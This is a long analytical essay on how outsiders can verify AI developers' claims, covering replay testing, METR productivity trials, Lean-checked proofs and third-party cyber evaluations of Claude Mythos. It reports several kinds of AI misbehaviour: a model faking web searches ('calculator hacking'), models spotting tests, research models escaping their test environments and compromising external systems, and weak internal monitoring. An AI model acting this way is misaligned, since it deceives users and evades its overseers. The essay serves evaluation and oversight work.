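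Usage data also seldom comes with a control group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have had these symptoms without ChatGPT, so the estimate doesn't measure how many people the chatbot made worse.

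OpenAI could learn more by randomly assigning users to two versions of the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.10%, it would need about 150,000 people on each version, which is far more than a typical group of invited testers but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. It would also have to keep both versions unchanged during the trial. In April 2025, it edited the system prompt two days after finishing the rollout and began replacing the model the next day, so complaints from one week to the next were about different systems.

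### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has since developed a way to test a new model on past conversations before releasing it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next answer. An automated grader counts various kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model to check how accurate the forecast was.

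OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with personal identifiers removed. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their software after the model's release. They forecast rates for earlier models in hindsight. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

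When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, made up of prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it correctly in 7. Forecast and actual rates were also strongly correlated (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but this is weaker evidence than it seems because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others.

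A harder test is whether replay predicts better than simply assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer on 11 of the 20 rates but no better overall by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It did better on the 11 rates that changed by at least half, where it was closer on 8. However, a developer does not know before release which rates will change that much, so it cannot use replay only for those.

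The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between their test software and the real service, which they think they can fix. In hindsight, their method would have revealed calculator hacking before it first appeared in public with GPT-5.1, which is encouraging but only one case.

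Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

The method can still miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a service with 100 million messages a day would still produce 500 failures a day at that rate. The method also depends on new users behaving like past ones. Misbehaviour rates varied considerably while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed between models, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

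Replaying a few hundred conversations could probably have exposed HH's flattery if the grader had been set up to check for it. A grader that predicted thumbs-up clicks would have made HH look like an improvement. Because the method generates only one answer per conversation, it cannot show how months of flattery affect a person.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test with public data. OpenAI tried it on five of its own models, using about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Williams and colleagues report that the WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An independent tester could run the same check through an API before a model's public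 release, if the developer allowed it.

### Whether users know that AI makes them faster

Users also can't easily tell how long a piece of work would have taken without AI, because nobody does the same work twice under the same conditions. AI developers still often cite users' estimates as evidence that a model is useful.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested such estimates in a randomised trial for METR. They paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on 246 tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers described each task and estimated how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5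 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. At that rate, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, and the programmers would believe it had taken 80. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38%.

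The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They knew which tasks would be long but misjudged how AI would change the time they took. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some found the work less tiring with AI, which is a benefit even if it saves no time, and may be why the work felt faster.

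This was a small trial of early-2025 tools, in projects where the programmers' own knowledge was hard to beat, so it doesn't show how today's much stronger models affect programmers. Its more lasting finding is that experienced people were wrong about whether the tools helped or hindered them, even after months of use.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original group took an estimated 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new group 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also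 cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

Withholding even one task can hide a large gain. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take 10 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without it but only 2 with it. AI reduces the total by 16%, from 110 hours to 92. If the programmer leaves out the last task to avoid the risk of doing it by hand, the trial shows no gain. Some people also worked on something else while AI agents ran, which made their tasks hard to time. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it in a control group.

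Surveys avoid this difficulty but bring back the original one. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had affected their work. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast, but estimates of how much more value they produced ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard their project hardly needs. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

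For future trials, METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. Another option is to randomly assign each programmer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Programmers could then no longer withhold particular tasks from random assignment, but those who refuse to work without AI would still not take part.

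## Mathematical proofs from unreleased models

Chatbot users and METR's programmers misjudged AI partly because they had no simple way to check whether its work was correct. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, so a developer can publish a proof to show that an unreleased model can do something very hard.

### The 2025 Olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, with full marks on five of the six. Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, OpenAI's model was a general-purpose language model, not one built for mathematics, and the company had no plans to release it in the coming months.

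OpenAI recruited former Olympiad medallists to mark its model's solutions, while the competition's official coordinators marked DeepMind's. The choice of markers mattered because both models scored 35, the lowest score that earned a gold medal, and losing a single point would have dropped either to silver. OpenAI's arrangement resembled Subquadratic's hiring of Appen, except that OpenAI published the solutions, so anyone who distrusted its markers could mark them again.

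The Olympiad was also a good test because the problems were new, so the models could not have seen the solutions in training. There were only six problems, so everyone knew how often each model had failed. But the published solutions gave no evidence of what had made OpenAI's model better. OpenAI credited new general-purpose techniques and hours of thinking time per problem, but gave no technical details.

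### Solutions that already existed

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and a website tracks which ones are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved" Erdős problems. As Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, Weil soon deleted the post. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution.

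Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is a different ability from solving the problems. The mistake was about the history of the problems, not the proofs, so catching it required someone who knew the literature. Checking every line of the proofs would not have exposed it, and public access to GPT-5 did not help.

In May 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, lists five later papers by other researchers that build on the disproof. The ten new results in that release include solutions to three more Erdős problems.

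### What a proof checker verifies

OpenAI accompanied the August results with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author of a Lean proof writes out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and theorems already proved. The reader therefore does not have to trust the author or even understand the argument.

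The reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author claims. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. A correct formal version is "for every N there is a p such that p > N and both p and p + 2 are prime". The version "for every N there is a p such that, if p > N, then both p and p + 2 are prime" looks almost the same but is trivial. It is true for p = 0 whether or not the conjecture holds, because 0 is never greater than a natural number N and so the condition never applies. Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

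A statement can also be faithful to the official problem but not be the question most experts wanted answered, as happened with OpenAI's next result.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction) and f is an outside force such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

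OpenAI announced on a call with reporters on 8 September 2026 that its agents had found a blowup. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, pointed out that outsiders had nothing to check. At that point the announcement was no stronger evidence than a demonstration. OpenAI then published an explanation and a Lean proof.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company searched for a solution using groups of AI agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The group that solved the problem had about 10,000 agents and produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version of the proof. In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that narrows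 and speeds up without limit, while its energy stays finite.

The official problem allows four answers. Under A and B, flows with no outside force always stay smooth, either in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats itself (B). Under C and D, some smooth outside force and some smooth starting flow lead to a breakdown in those same two settings. OpenAI's agents proved C and D. C does not rule out A, because A covers only flows with no outside force.

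Most experts cared about the version without a force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that OpenAI had settled the Clay problem but not the main one (*Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*). Three other mathematicians had by then proved that OpenAI's method could never work without the force. The main problem stayed open for only two more months. On 20 November, the mathematician Terence Tao announced a proof of blowup without any force by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had used AI heavily (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

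### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced another proof the same day. He said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, while working with an unreleased version of Claude. According to Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, the proof was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge published it as Lean code without a conventional paper.

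The Lean community checked the proof in about a day. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main library of mathematics, jointly certified the statement and the proof. They used four criteria that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published eight days before the announcement, so nobody had chosen the criteria to suit this proof.

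Buzzard's first criterion was that the statement must be right. Alpöge had proved the version already in the library, which number theorists had examined many times. In ordinary notation, the statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. (ζ is the Riemann zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to other values of s.) A reader can check this one-line statement and the definitions behind it without reading the 17 million lines of code that prove it.

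The second criterion was that the whole proof must compile. Compiling it took about 100 gigabytes of memory, and dozens of people reported success, with identical output files. The third criterion guarded against a changed definition or an extra axiom hidden in the code. Volunteers wrote the hypothesis in a separate file that used only the standard library, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved that same statement.

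Buzzard's last criterion dealt with mistakes in Lean itself, whose kernel has had at least one serious bug. The volunteers exported the proof as a 61.6-gigabyte file and ran it through several independently written kernels. One accepted the proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds and another in 3 minutes 15 seconds. Exporting and checking the proof did not require access to the unreleased Claude.

Mathematicians can check a proof without understanding it. Tao ranked November's results by how "digested" they were, from a readable proof about a simpler fluid equation to the Riemann hypothesis. In September, five days before the Navier–Stokes announcement, he had warned about a company that runs a huge search in private and hides the process. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises his concern that the problem would then be technically solved while mathematics gained almost nothing. That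 would be a serious loss for mathematicians, but it would not weaken the proof as evidence of what the model can do.

### How many problems the model tried

A published proof shows that a system succeeded once, but not how many problems it tried. Suppose two laboratories each publish a solution to one hard problem. The first tried only that problem, while the second tried 1,000 of similar difficulty and solved only one. Their publications could look the same, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 2.5% to 100% for the first laboratory and about 0.003% to 0.56% for the second.

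A low success rate matters less for mathematical proofs than for medical advice, because a checker can reject the failed proofs. It mainly raises the cost of a solution. If each attempt costs $2,000, a laboratory that succeeds on its first attempt pays $2,000, while one that needs 1,000 attempts pays $2 million.

OpenAI has disclosed different amounts about its three releases of 2026.

| Release | Problems tried | Computing | Human part |
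|---|---|---|---|
| August: ten results | Not stated | About $2,000 of tokens | Staff prepared the manuscripts with the model |
| September: Navier–Stokes | All open Millennium problems and some others | Several million dollars | Staff steered the groups of agents |
| October: 722 manuscripts | About 4,000 | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result | Usually a single prompt |

Willison (2026) noted that in the August announcement OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without solving them. He also took the $2,000 to be the cost per problem, though OpenAI's wording reads more like a total.

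The October release was much more informative. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), the 722 manuscripts came from the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof and fell into 372 families of results. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems it tried. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the model spent about 32 hours thinking per success, including failures, rather than three. Both figures are rough, because a family may cover several problems and OpenAI chose which problems to try.

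Not all of these manuscripts have Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that some of those without one could have errors. Mathematicians have to check those by reading them. If each of 200 manuscripts took a week to check, one specialist would need about four years to check them all.

The cleanest way to fix the number of attempts is to have someone else set the problems, as at the Olympiad. First Proof did this for harder mathematics, with ten research problems whose authors had kept the solutions unpublished. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten.

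### Human help and earlier work

Checking a proof in Lean does not show whether a person or a machine wrote it, so the public depends on the developer's account of who did what. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote to Alpöge that the model had solved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. OpenAI's published account describes more human input than that. Staff assigned different versions of the problem to separate groups. When nearly 100 agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about frictionless fluids, staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution. Staff later used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

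The agents seem to have produced the mathematics, while people directed the search. The result is strong evidence of what the model can do with expert managers and millions of dollars of computing. It is weaker evidence of what one mathematician could get from the same model in an afternoon. The October manuscripts provide some of that evidence, since most of them came from one prompt to one agent.

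The strategy also originated with human mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years building blowups out of an infinite sequence of smooth layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, which broke the Clay rules. The remaining step was to keep the total force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

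### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge had been taking the same approach in a private collaboration, using models from several companies, including OpenAI. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, with a smooth outside force. They published it shortly before midnight on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement.

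According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI focused on outside forces, a part of the problem that most researchers ignored, only after learning of the pair's work. Quanta Magazine took his statement to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have gained access to work the pair had done with OpenAI's models, but Buckmaster did not claim to know that this had happened.

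OpenAI agrees that it started work because of rumours. It began on 1 September, after hearing that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and says it realised only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, or that anyone looked up specific user data to solve the problem. It also says that it assigned the versions of the problem with and without a force to separate groups, and that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. But it wrote that it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely.

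The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI offered to share the credit. Bubeck denies trying to exclude Alpöge, and his first message to Alpöge promised that "all the academic accolades" would go to the pair. OpenAI recognises that the pair were first to the result on the Euler equations with a force, but claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself.

The proof cannot settle any of this. An independent auditor would need OpenAI's prompts, its access logs and a record of its training data. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the rumour may have helped, since people try harder on a problem when they believe someone has just solved it. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have protected part of their claim by publishing a hash of their Lean file in August. The hash would have shown that they had the Euler proof by then, without revealing it, but it would not have shown what OpenAI knew.

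Releasing the model now would not settle the dispute either. Anyone could give it the Navier–Stokes problem, but it could look up the answer if it had internet access, or may have learned it in later training. A fair repeat of the test would need the September model, without access to anything published since.

Release would also help mathematicians by letting them choose the problems. In September, an independent advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. The group feared a "two-tier system" in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. Publishing the prompts and costs would answer many of the doubts about the number of attempts and human help even if the model stayed private, but the companies would still have an unfair advantage.

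### Where else this works

A developer can demonstrate a private model's ability in this way wherever answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number may be beyond any existing computer, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed answer in a fraction of a second by multiplying the factors. Cryptography and computer security offer many similar tests because an attack on a test system either works or fails, though publishing the evidence may be dangerous. Willison describes both OpenAI's ten proofs and Anthropic's use of Claude to search for cryptographic weaknesses.

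In optimisation, if a model finds a shorter delivery route, a clerk can check it by adding up the distances, but showing that no shorter route exists requires a proof. Software is harder to check because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. METR's reviewers found that code can pass its tests and still not be fit to merge. A laboratory can test a newly designed protein within weeks or months, while a drug needs years of trials. For legal advice, teaching or business strategy, experts may never agree on whether an answer was right. One of OpenAI's Olympiad researchers told Scientific American that the tasks that matter for artificial general intelligence will be more loosely specified and harder to judge.

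Even in mathematics, the method works only for claims that a model can do something. A developer who says that a model cannot help an attacker, or will not deceive its users, cannot prove it by publishing a single output. Outsiders can test such a claim only by trying to make the model fail, which requires access to it.

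## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld and tested by selected outsiders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The company considered the model too good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had models as strong. Everyone else had to rely on what Anthropic and these outsiders reported.

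### A warning that was also publicity

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the access programme, reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic concluded that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at this work. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company also published a 244-page model card (a document describing the model and its tests), its first for a model it was not selling.

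Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes the argument that followed over whether the model would lead to much more AI-aided hacking or Anthropic was hyping a fairly normal improvement. The suspicion of hype was reasonable, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors how good it is. But withholding the model cost Anthropic sales. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later listed the delay among safety decisions that had been expensive for the company, and acknowledged that critics could suggest ulterior motives for each. Such motives would say little about whether the model was dangerous, since a company seeking publicity can still be telling the truth.

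### What software maintainers confirmed

Experts can check a reported software flaw, as they can a proof, without access to the model that found it. The best public confirmation came from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's account of fixing 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model, had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla was working with Anthropic, but it had little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own browser.

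SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that the same Firefox release addressed just over 40 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of security flaws), only three of which credited Claude. The numbers are compatible because one entry can cover many bugs, but most of the 271 have no entry of their own, so outsiders can't easily judge how serious each one was. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found all of them. That fits Anthropic's claim, which made an exception for the most skilled people, but it means the model's main advantage was probably speed and cost.

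The twelvefold increase over Opus 4.6 does not come from a controlled comparison. Opus searched first, which probably left fewer easy flaws to find and makes the later total more impressive. But Mozilla's team had learned from the first scan how to use a model for this work, and may have spent more on the second. A fair test would run both models on the same old version of Firefox with the same budget. In April only invited organisations could have run that test, because the public had access to Opus but not to Mythos Preview.

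### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also had early access. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the Institute had run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with older models.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the Institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

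Small gains at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each one 90% of the time would finish in 3% of attempts (0.9³²), compared with 19% at 95% per step and 52% at 98%. Mythos Preview's lead therefore looks larger when judged by its being the first model to finish than by the average number of steps completed, although an attacker cares mostly about finishing.

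The simulation had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also got stuck on a second network, modelled on industrial systems. The Institute concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Willison (2026) wrote that the results backed up Anthropic's claims, by which he meant the claim that the model was exceptionally good at finding flaws. The journalist Tom Quinn wrote that the question was still open, but he was judging the claim that the model was a fundamental threat to cybersecurity.

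A month later, the Institute tested a newer version. The new version completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version, and the second network in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one on the first network about a quarter of the time. Completing the second network is better evidence of progress, because no model had done it before.

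The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* puts these results in a longer trend. In November 2025 the Institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview was well above even the faster trend, but so was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic was therefore right that its model was an unusually large advance, though OpenAI soon made a similar one, which limited how much time Anthropic could give defenders by withholding its own model.

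### One model under two names

Anthropic then widened access in steps. In August it built the successor model, Mythos 5, into a security product, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains. In October it set up three levels of access for approved security professionals. On 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

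The public can learn a lot about Mythos 5.2 by using Fable 5.2 for ordinary tasks. It cannot learn much about the abilities that Fable's safeguards block. Suppose the underlying model would complete a certain task with probability c, and the safeguards independently stop it with probability b. A user then sees it succeed with probability

c(1 − b)

If the user sees a success rate of 2%, the model may be bad at the task and never blocked (c = 2%, b = 0), or perfect at it and almost always blocked (c = 100%, b = 98%).

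Setting aside the attempts that ended in an open refusal helps a user only a little, because the remaining tasks are the ones the safeguards classified as harmless, and skill at those may not carry over to the others. A user who gets past the safeguards learns that the model can do at least what it then did, but failing to get past them reveals nothing about the model's limits.

Testing a model without safeguards measures what it could do for an insider, a thief who stole the weights, or a user who defeated the safeguards, but not what an ordinary customer can get from it. Deciding whether to release a model requires testing it both with and without safeguards.

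In December the AI Security Institute published the results of a test that ordinary customers could not have run. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, took over the Institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The network was hardened, and the Institute had not planted any weakness in it, so the result partly answers Quinn's doubt about well-defended systems. But the network still had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the Institute had intended. The Institute considers the result consistent with OpenAI's decision to put both models in its "Critical" category for cyber risk.

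### Access, time and the right to publish

Selected testers can therefore answer questions that the public cannot, if the developer gives them enough time and information. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did so well that METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR wrote that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. In September METR (2026) had API access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, half the European Union's suggested minimum. It based its assessment mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. An outside expert can notice gaps in such material, but the scores still came from the developer.

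In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards were good. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

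METR's reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. Using the released models would not have corrected this, because the monitoring happens inside the company. Readers of the review can't see the examples either, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

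METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing.

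| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September: test of Mythos 5.1 | API for 10 business days, benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview | Review and edit | METR wrote the draft and approved the final text |
| October: review of misalignment risk | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
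| November: assessment of faster AI research | Extensive private data | Redact private information, though METR could disclose this | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

METR could publish the smallest share of its evidence when it had seen the most. This makes sense because a company has more to lose when testers see its trade secrets, so it will want more control over what they publish. The public then gets a better-informed verdict but less evidence to check it with. Deep access does not always have this result. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

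### Who can dismiss the tester

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and holds only authority that Anthropic could revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those people. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

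METR's record is a good reply to part of this. It was not paid for the September test. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by July. A tester who only wanted another invitation would probably not have published either criticism. But Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, while a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. The AI Security Institute is in a better position because it belongs to a government, although it too depends on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models.

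In October, Anthropic moved closer to the banking arrangement, in which some regulators' staff work inside the bank. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's, to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, who now leads policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Repeatability may be harder to provide than expertise, because nobody can rerun a judgement that six people formed over several weeks inside a company the way anyone with an API key can rerun a benchmark.

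### Incidents that outsiders could not see

In a 2026 *Science* article, *Who checks what AI can do?*, the security researcher Thorsten Holz argued more broadly that the most important findings about leading AI systems are also the hardest to verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting this, but nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

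Such events can easily go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of records the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In all four cases, a misconfigured test had connected the model to the internet.

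The company had overlooked one of its incidents for seven months and found it while preparing to show its records to someone else. Outside testing can lead a developer to examine its records more carefully before the testers have read anything. Testers can also find problems themselves, as when the AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5 in one of the institute's tests.

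Public release would have been a poor way to find the four incidents, because the models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its products.

### Testing while both sides keep secrets

Some of the conflict between access and secrecy may have a technical solution. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out that testers have secrets too. Let P_M be the information that a model's owner wants to hide and R_E the information that an evaluator needs. P_E and R_M are the same with the roles reversed. The two sides have what the researchers call a mutual privacy problem if

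P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

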